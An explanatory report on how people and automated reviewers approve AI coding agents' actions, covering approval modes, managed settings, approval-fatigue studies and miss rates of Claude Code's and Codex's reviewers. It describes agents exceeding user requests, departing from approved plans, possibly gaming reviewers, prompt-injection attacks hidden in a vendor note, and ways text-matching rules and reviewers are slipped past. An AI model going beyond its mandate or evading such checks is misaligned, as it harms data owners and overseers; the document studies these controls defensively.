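| When the agent pauses | At every action (Gemini CLI's restricted mode); when an action would leave the sandbox (Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode); when the risk looks high (Cursor); when the agent's confidence is low (Microsoft Agent Framework) |
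| What the person can answer | Yes or no (ChatGPT Actions); yes, no, or yes from now on (Claude Code, Copilot's command-line version); approve, edit or reject (LangChain); approve with comments (Devin) |
| What the person sees | Little beyond the question (ChatGPT Actions); the raw command (Claude Code); the changes to the code (Devin); a summary with details on request (GitHub Copilot's agent mode) |

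Suppose the company requires a person to approve every deletion of customer rows. In Devin, that person might approve a plan that mentions removing inactive customers without seeing the command or the number of rows, 40,000. In Codex, whether the person is asked might depend on whether the database is inside the sandbox. In Cursor, it would depend on how the product rates the risk. A LangChain developer could let the approver change the command to mark the rows as inactive instead of deleting them, which may well be the best option, but an approver in ChatGPT Actions could only say yes or no.

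Cursor and Copilot also divide control between users and administrators differently. Copilot's command-line version lets the user allow tools for a whole session, and has a "YOLO" mode that skips every approval. Cursor has a similar Auto-Run mode, but also lets administrators allow an action, show a warning, require a further check or forbid the action.

The survey relied on public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material. Part of the survey is already out of date. Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check an agent's actions against the user's intent, but Claude Code and CoCo now do. A company that based its rule on the products available in April would have had to revise it by autumn.

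### What managed settings fix

Managed settings solve much of the problem within one product. A company can use them to set a default mode, forbid other modes and block particular actions. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

A pinned default sets only the mode a session starts in, and a Claude Code user can override it at launch or switch modes later. Forbidding a mode is a stronger control, because once an administrator disables bypass mode, the contractor can't use it, regardless of the settings in the contractor's own files.

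A managed deny-rule is firmer still, since no user-chosen file or mode can override it. Anthropic's *managed settings* explains that administrators can also make Claude Code ignore every permission rule except the company's own, which disables all the allow-rules employees have collected. Codex allows something similar for individual commands. In OpenAI's example, the company permits only the "on-request" policy and forces a prompt whenever the agent tries to open a command shell, whether the employee is using the command line, the desktop app or a code editor.

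These tools still can't express the company's rule about customer rows.

The first difficulty is that a rule in a settings file can't express the threshold. The database tool in the example connects to Claude Code through MCP, the protocol described earlier. According to Anthropic, a settings rule can name an MCP tool but can't refer to the details of a call. The company can therefore require approval for every use of the database tool or for none, but it can't require approval only for deletions of more than 1,000 rows. To do that, it would have to write and maintain a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call or force a prompt. The hook would have to read each database command and estimate how many rows it will delete.

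Anthropic lets an organisation mark certain connected tools so that Claude Code asks for approval before every call, even in bypass mode. This is close to a real approval gate, but the request goes to whoever started the agent, not to the head of customer data.

An agent can also accidentally bypass a rule that matches the text of a command. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` won't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. A company that blocks the usual database command should therefore expect an agent to occasionally reach the database another way, perhaps by writing a script.

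### What managed settings don't reach

Even within Anthropic's own products, a company's policy may not reach every session. The company can put the policy on each employee's device or set it in Anthropic's online console, and the table shows which sessions read it from each place. Cowork is an agent in the Claude desktop app that runs on Claude Code. Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, runs its sessions in the cloud.

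| Session | Reads the policy on the device? | Reads the policy in the console? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the employee's computer | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | No | Yes |
| Cowork on the employee's computer | Yes, by default | No |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's servers | No | No |
| Claude Tag in Anthropic's cloud | No | No |

Claude Tag has separate administrator settings. For the rest, a careful company would use both the console and device policies, and Anthropic's *server managed settings* recommends this for companies whose developers run cloud sessions. But the two policies can conflict. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains a policy and ignores most of the settings in the others. Even if the console sets only the default model, a deny rule in the file on the device may have no effect. Anthropic notes that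 Claude Code gives no warning about the sources it skipped, although its status page lists them. Administrators can configure it to combine the sources.

These settings work only in one vendor's products. The policy for Claude Code has no effect on the finance manager's CoCo, so the company needs a separate policy for each platform and someone to keep them consistent. Each vendor also changes its modes and defaults on its own schedule. Anthropic, for example, changed its default twice between August and late autumn, first for individuals and small teams and then for everyone else.

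Agents built into business software are even harder for a company to control. An agent that merges duplicate customer records in the company's sales software probably runs on the vendor's servers and never reads files on employees' laptops. The company can use only the controls the vendor offers. An administrator may be able to switch the agent off but not to make it ask before merging more than 1,000 records.

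The developer of a home-built agent decides how its actions get approved. Anthropic sells a kit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code, and agents built with it do read managed settings on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic, when no rule or mode settles a call, the kit passes it to a function that the developer wrote. That function might message the head of customer data and wait for a reply, or it might be a single line that approves every call, which a developer could easily write for testing and forget to remove. An agent built with another company's kit wouldn't read the managed settings.

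An administrator can't configure an agent that nobody has reported. An employee who connects a personal account to the customer table, or leaves a script running on a forgotten server, has created an agent with no company policy applied to it.

### The case for letting users decide

All this might suggest that companies should take approval settings away from users altogether. There are good reasons not to.

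Users know details of the task that determine whether an action is safe. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that proposes to delete every temporary file in a project's folder. Whether this is safe depends on how the person has organised the project, which neither a list of forbidden commands nor a model reading the instructions can determine with certainty. They argue that only the user has some of the missing information, so better models won't remove the need to ask. They also cite research in which agents that could ask clarifying questions completed up to 74% more tasks than agents that couldn't. A security team writing rules for the whole company has even less information about the folder than the model has.

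Strict rules also drive people to work around them. According to Anthropic, fatigue with permission prompts had been pushing engineers at Gusto, which adopted auto mode, toward bypassing the checks entirely. This is a vendor's account of a customer, and the prompts came from the product rather than a central rule, but a central rule that produced as many prompts would probably have the same effect. If a company also disabled bypass mode, some engineers would presumably switch to an agent the company doesn't manage, leaving it with less control than before.

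Central rules can also break legitimate work. The switch that makes Claude Code apply only the company's rules also removes the permissions that let Cowork write to its own working folders. Anthropic warns that Cowork can't show a prompt for those writes in sessions that ask before edits. An administrator trying to prevent careless deletions could therefore stop employees from saving documents.

However, the user's judgement deserves the most weight when a mistake would mainly affect the user's own work, and much less when it would affect someone else's. Wang and colleagues treat security mainly as a question of whether an action matches what the user intended. Deleting the 40,000 customers would match the analyst's intention and still remove the people who order by telephone.

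That suggests dividing the settings by whom an action affects. Employees could decide how an agent edits files in their own folders, runs tests or drafts a query. The company would set the rules for shared records, payments, messages to customers and live services. Codex already separates fixed requirements from adjustable defaults, which fits this division, and Claude Code can approximate it with a few managed rules. The company's rules have to stay few, or the prompts will drive people away again. They also have to apply to the customer table itself, whichever agent is trying to change it, which no product's user settings can do.

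## Do people catch the dangerous actions they are asked to approve?

People mostly don't catch dangerous actions when requests come often and dangerous ones are rare. In an experiment with 1,053 people, about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. People do much better in studies where bad requests are common and the prompt explains what will happen, but even in the best of those studies they approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

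A company can require the head of customer data to approve every large deletion, but this protects the data only if that person rejects the harmful ones.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with the mode's automated reviewer, which is a second model.

It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

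Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. That is a catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous actions a reviewer blocks, of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
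| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check behind the software. Of the 116 commands that the software allowed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. If people and software had missed commands independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that got past the software were therefore probably harder for people too. A company that uses both a person and an automated reviewer can expect the two together to miss more than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

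The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue surely explains some of the drop, but part of it could be due to differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who click fastest are more likely to get past 50 prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

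Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. The company takes a rate this high as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

Reviewers may well be approving requests carelessly, but a high approval rate alone can't prove it, because the requests may have been safe. IMDA's warning sign has the same weakness. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves only 97%, which looks stricter, but will usually let all 10 dangerous ones through.

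To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous. In the experiment, that is known for one command per tester. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether the 143 refusals came from recognising danger or from a habit of refusing. If the testers refused safe commands about as rarely as ordinary users refuse prompts, around 3% of the time, then some of them did recognise the danger, but far too few.

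The approval rate also leaves out actions that run without asking the user, who therefore has no chance to refuse them. New users of Claude Code let every action run automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic usage study.

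Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, about thirteen times the rate for commands. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how much more careful people are with plans. Still, the figure suggests that many people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A plan describes the work in terms the user already cares about, while a permission prompt often shows a line of code from the middle of a task.

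### Would a named approver do better?

The head of customer data, handling a few serious requests a week, would probably do better than the testers did, but how much better is uncertain because some differences between the two situations favor the testers.

The clearest advantage that people approving actions at work have over testers is that they have something to lose. A tester who approved a bad command didn't have to repair the damage, while the head of customer data might spend the next week restoring the table. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

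Even people with a stake in the work sometimes approve serious damage to it. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the harm. The figure isn't a catch rate, because nobody counted how many such actions users had refused.

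*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing so more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, and a developer on a medical system may have a stricter idea of what "close review" means. Still, the survey gives no reason to think that high stakes alone make people careful.

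Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference small enough to be chance). Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents than among those who didn't, 70% against 43%. This link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more.

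Fewer requests should help a named approver too, given how the testers' catch rate fell over a session. But three other differences work against them:

- **The command was clearly dangerous.** A real request to delete 40,000 inactive customers looks like ordinary housekeeping.
- **Each session contained one dangerous command.** A real approver might see 200 legitimate deletions before a bad one, and would reasonably come to expect that deletions are fine.
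- **The testers had been following the work.** A named approver may see the request with no idea what the agent has been doing for the past hour.

It is less clear how knowing they were in a study affected the testers. It could have made them more alert than people at work, or it could have assured them that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. Their background also matters, because someone who doesn't write code for a living would have been less likely to recognise the command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article, while the caption of its chart, as quoted by Willison (2026), calls them "paid developers".

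Anthropic had an interest in the result, because a low score for people, like the usage figures, helped the case for auto mode. It also designed the permission prompt, so the 13.6% partly measures how well that prompt explains a command. Neither point makes the result wrong. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden instructions, but he accepts that people who must constantly approve actions won't behave safely.

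The 13.6% figure therefore seems a fair estimate for someone clicking through a stream of commands in code they don't own, but a poor one for the head of customer data. Anthropic doesn't apply it to every reviewer either, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What the approver sees

Two smaller experiments show that people can do much better than the testers.

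Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually, using plain-language descriptions, blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

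Some of the 7 actions were hardly dangerous. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many people would welcome. Only 7 participants let it post publicly that the user was travelling, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. If the phone call were excluded, the participants' catch rate would be about 68%.

People can therefore judge an agent's actions when the descriptions are clear and a bad action turns up every few minutes, but neither condition is typical at work. The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% can't be attributed to any one cause, because the two studies differ in almost everything, including the people, the tasks and what counted as a bad action.

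*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the prompt. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are fine, so someone who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

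The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them bad, and divided the volunteers among four kinds of prompt:

| What the approver saw | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
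| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. Arranging it around the consequence, for example by stating that the file "was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that it made no difference. The best prompt also took people twice as long to answer as the simplest one and led them to refuse slightly more legitimate work.

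Many real prompts resemble the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same cases, the user got a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

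In cases like that, the person may have paid full attention and still lacked the information needed to judge the action. If the prompt for the customer deletion shows only a database command, the head of customer data can study it for ten minutes without learning how many customers it would delete. A company that blames such an approval on fatigue will try to make the person more attentive when it should add the missing information to the prompt.

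### Older research on warnings and attention

Security and medical researchers studied the same problem long before companies had agents to supervise. A browser warning differs in important ways from an agent's request, so their work serves here as historical background, but it explains why nobody should have expected approval prompts to work well for long.

Browsers have warned people about unsafe websites for many years. Wang and colleagues repeat a common claim that people click through more than 90% of one kind of warning without reading it. This claim is probably too sweeping. Hossain and colleagues cite a large 2013 field study in which a warning's effect depended strongly on its design. They also cite 2010 research in which people accepted consent dialogs more readily when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. In a 2012 study they cite, few people read or understood the permissions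 that phone apps requested at installation.

In medicine, this problem is called alert fatigue. Clinical software warns doctors about risks such as a dangerous prescription, and doctors often override the warnings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to a 2017 study of how workload and repeated alerts affect doctors' responses, and suggest tracking whether people who oversee agents disagree with them less often as they tire. A tired doctor who dismisses an alert is like a tired approver who presses "yes", because both responses let the work continue.

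A third line of research is about vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Wu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that people monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Approvers nearly always are, because approving is seldom anyone's whole job.

Agents add a difficulty that older systems mostly lacked. A browser warning tells people that something is probably wrong, but an approval prompt usually appears because an action belongs to a category, such as writing to a database, and doesn't indicate whether this particular write is a mistake. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had secretly turned against them. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. That share was 20% with a standing reminder of the risk and 25%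 with an alert that interrupted their work. Participants had to notice a problem unprompted, which is harder than answering a direct question about one action.

### Does approving wear people down for good?

Approval fatigue might be temporary, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents also do slower, more lasting damage by weakening the skills their overseers need.

They argue that an approver must understand the work, keep track of what the agent is doing, and become suspicious at the right moment. People keep these abilities through practice, but an agent takes over the work that would have provided it. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the person who should be checking them is usually the one who wants the task finished.

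Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an irony of automation. As a system improves, people handle only the rare and difficult cases, for which they are then out of practice.

They add that the decline could reinforce itself, even if no developer intends it. Developers often judge and train AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and later approvers will find less to question.

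The authors answer three objections:

1. **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as the work unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.
2. **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree. But a tired person won't read a better log either, and an explanation can itself be wrong or create unearned trust.
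3. **Better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has yet shown this, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on the preferences of worn-down users could make the problem worse.

The second reply is the strongest, and the experiments are consistent with it. Even with Hossain and colleagues' much improved prompt, people who were fresh and expecting trouble approved 24.2% of the bad requests.

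The claim about lasting damage has much weaker support. The paper's evidence for the loss of skill comes from studies of other uses of AI, developers' accounts of their own experience, and early research into brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. None of this evidence comes from tracking approvers for months to measure whether their catch rate falls. The drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it doesn't rule out the objection that people will adapt.

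Even so, the argument is a good reason to choose approvers carefully. If agents have managed the customer table for two years, its owner may no longer know which other systems read it, and that knowledge was the reason for choosing the owner. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers regularly do some of the underlying work without AI. They also suggest not choosing anyone who benefits from the approval, which would rule out the analyst.

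### Ways to improve review

Experiments have tested a few of the common suggestions for improving human review, but they mostly measured speed or satisfaction rather than whether people caught more dangerous actions.

**Approving plans** replaces dozens of small questions with one larger one. People seem to engage more with plans, but not always. Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed 10 software practitioners for *Waypoint* (2026), and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. *Waypoint* also cites another company's deployment, in which engineers approved 82% of plans.

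Felder and colleagues then built a tool that separates a plan's assumptions and important decisions from the technical detail, and lets the reviewer comment on each. In a test, 16 developers reported more control over the agent's work than with the ordinary planning features of Claude Code and Codex, but spent longer on review. The test didn't include a planted danger, so it didn't measure whether the developers would have spotted one.

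Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers treat a plan as a faithful account of what the agent does, and check the plan instead of the result. But Felder and colleagues cite research that found agents frequently depart from their plans. A deletion mentioned in an approved plan therefore still needs its own gate.

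**Batching** means reviewing related actions together. The closest test is *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), in which 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, checkpoints during the task cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. This is good evidence against leaving all review to the end, but the study did not test whether one decision on 30 deletions is safer than 30 separate decisions. A batch gives the approver more context, but the approver can also miss one bad deletion among 29 good ones.

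Users seem to want agents to check in at selected points. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

**Deliberate friction** makes the approver think before answering. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people approving an agent's actions record their own view before seeing the agent's, or name the assumption their approval depends on, but they didn't test either idea. The closest evidence comes from an interrupting alert tested by Li and colleagues. It roughly tripled the share of people who noticed an attack, but three-quarters still didn't notice. People also tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, and the previous section showed how developers respond to prompts they dislike. Friction makes sense for a handful of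 serious actions but would be too much on every file edit.

**Planted test requests** are dangerous-looking requests that a company inserts to see whether its approvers refuse them. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving approvers who miss them a break, a change of duties or retraining. Nobody in these studies has tested whether this improves review over time, but Anthropic's experiment shows that planted requests can measure how often approvers catch dangerous actions. A company could test its own approvers this way, changing only the text of a request and making sure that approving it runs nothing. The resulting catch rate would be more useful to the company than anyone else's figure because it would reflect its own people and prompts.

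An approver who refuses 8 of 10 planted dangerous requests could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so a company would have to combine results from several approvers or many months. It would also need to plant safe requests, or approvers could score perfectly by refusing everything. The tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as the authors acknowledge. If managers use the scores in performance reviews, approvers will have a reason to focus on spotting the tests.

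**Limits on requests per person**, enforced breaks and rotating the duty among several people are also only proposals. The fall in the testers' catch rate is a good argument for a limit well below 50 prompts in one sitting, though no study gives the right number. But rest can't fully solve the problem, because about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers either. Yan had a second group of 35 people set standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the people who answered every prompt. Most had chosen "ask" for nearly everything, which left the decision until the prompt appeared,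 and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, though Yan's study can't confirm that. Some of this group were recruited later, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

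## How much of the approving can software do?

Software can do most of the routine approving, and it catches clearly dangerous commands far more often than people who click through prompts. But the automated reviewers built into coding agents mainly check whether an action fits the user's request, so they can approve in the analyst's place but can't give consent for the head of customer data.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

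Suppose the analyst runs Claude Code in auto mode and asks it to tidy the customer database. Anthropic gives a fixed order of checks for each action the agent proposes:

1. **Written rules.** With a few exceptions, any allow-rule, ask-rule or deny-rule that matches the action settles the matter.
2. **Low-risk actions.** The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without review, apart from sensitive ones such as Claude Code's own settings.
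3. **The automated reviewer.** A second model judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools.
4. **After a block.** The agent usually receives the name of the rule it broke and looks for a safer way to continue.

Unless someone has written a rule for the database tool, the command to delete 40,000 rows goes to the reviewer.

Anthropic's engineers first built the reviewer to work in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

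The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the engineers didn't want the agent to persuade it to approve something. They also withhold the results of tool calls, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision. In their tests, adding both back made the reviewer worse at catching agents that overstepped. Anthropic describes these limits for reviews that Claude Code requests itself, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the reviewing.

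Withholding results makes it harder for a reviewer to enforce limits on the size of an action. In the database example, an earlier query returned a count of 40,000 inactive customers to the agent. A reviewer that never receives this result has only the command, which might delete everyone whose last login was before a certain date. It can identify a bulk deletion but can't determine whether 40 rows or 40,000 would be deleted, so it can't apply a company limit of 1,000 unless the company writes a hook that passes it the count.

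### What the user can and can't clear

Anthropic divides the reviewer's rules into hard and soft blocks. The built-in hard block covers sending code, secrets or other sensitive data outside the trusted environment. The reviewer will not approve this even if the user asks, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The soft blocks cover much more, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, new access permissions and merging code that no person has approved. A user can clear most of them by describing the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history, but "force-push this branch" does.

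"Tidy the database" is just as vague, so the reviewer would probably block the deletion. If the analyst then wrote "delete the customers who haven't logged in for three years", the deletion could go ahead with the analyst's explicit consent, but the table's owner still wouldn't have heard about it.

A company can add its own soft blocks, but a developer's personal exceptions can override them. Anthropic therefore recommends a managed deny-rule for anything that must never run.

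Users can also set limits in conversation. If the analyst writes "wait until I've checked before deleting anything", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block. However, it looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

Some actions need a person's approval even in auto mode, including calls to tools that the organisation has set to always ask. Claude Code also normally asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk. In a terminal, it refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

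After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked while the agent continues with other work. Claude Code also refuses an action if the reviewer returns no verdict.

Enterprise customers now get auto mode by default in Claude Code. It began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic extended it to interactive sessions on every plan and provider on 28 September, according to the company's change log. Organisations using the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode by default. Anthropic's other apps are on a separate schedule, and in October the company said it would email enterprise administrators before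 changing the default in those apps.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

Codex has a similar reviewer, but it handles a narrower set of requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer checks only the actions for which Codex would otherwise have asked a person for approval.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Nearly everything that written rules don't settle, except reading and edits in the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that require approval |
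| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, most tool calls and the project's instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results |
| What happens after repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, prompts return | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the current turn |
| How a user can overrule a block | By naming the exact action, for most soft blocks | By approving one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

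An earlier query could show Codex's reviewer that the deletion covers 40,000 rows. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. But the tool results it reads can also contain text planted by an attacker. If the database tool's settings don't require approval for a deletion, the request never reaches the reviewer.

OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than in manual mode, and that the automated reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it examines. The drop in stops shows how much time the feature can save, but the 99% approval rate, like the 97% rate for people, doesn't show how many of the approved actions were dangerous. OpenAI tested safety partly on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. It also watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer.

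### How often auto mode misses

The tester experiment used commands that were clearly dangerous. Other tests of auto mode used different material and gave different miss rates:

| What the reviewer had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
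| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after Anthropic's fixes | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for a company worried about well-meaning agents, but with a sample of 52, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also comes from an older version of the reviewer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the customer deletion.

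Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the reviewer and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks in this second set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

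Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions could make agents do serious harm, such as committing fraud or leaking data. Anthropic commissioned the test, which involved 720 attempts. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode's reviewer accounts for little of this gap, because the Claude models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Even in bypass mode, only 0.09% succeeded against them.

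The reviewer may have mattered more for Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% in Full Access mode, but some of the improvement could have come from the sandbox that Auto-review works within. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

### What real sessions show

Anthropic's flagged sessions from May and June 2026 are the only evidence here on how much harm happened in real use. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

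This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their mode. Auto mode was then a research preview that people had to turn on. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and anyone who followed that advice put their riskiest work in the manual group.

Suppose, as an invented example, that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and 1% of the others, in both manual and auto mode. If 59% of the manual sessions touch production but only 16% of the auto mode sessions do, the overall rate of serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. Auto mode would look much safer, even though the two modes are equally safe.

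The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode sessions probably last longer, which gives an agent more time to do harm. The model that graded the harm may also classify actions as the reviewer does, and so miss the same dangerous ones. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and have people check the results.

### What happens when a person and software both review

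The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on which reviewer can overrule the other. Both reviewers in the tester experiment judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so the benefit can be worked out for each arrangement.

| Who decides | Commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Software alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| The person can overrule every block by software | 137 | 13.0% |

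If either the software or a person can block a command, adding human review catches only six more commands than the software alone, and a person has to read every request, including the harmless ones.

In the last row, the person reads only the commands that the software blocked, which takes much less time. But if the person behaves as the testers did, they approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands. The result is slightly worse than having no software, because the person cannot refuse the six commands that the software missed.

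Real people would probably do better than this, because the study's testers saw only an ordinary prompt, and someone told that software had blocked a command would have a reason to look harder. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused 75.8% of bad requests with the best prompt. If people who saw a warning upheld the same share of the blocks, the combined system would catch about 710 commands, or 67%. That is far more than 13%, but still well below what the software would catch alone.

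People need a way to overrule the software because it sometimes blocks legitimate work, and those mistakes can outnumber the dangerous actions it stops. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic reports, the software would block about 9 of the dangerous actions and about 40 safe ones. Someone reviewing those 49 blocks would soon learn that overruling the software is usually right, and might then approve the 9 dangerous actions as well.

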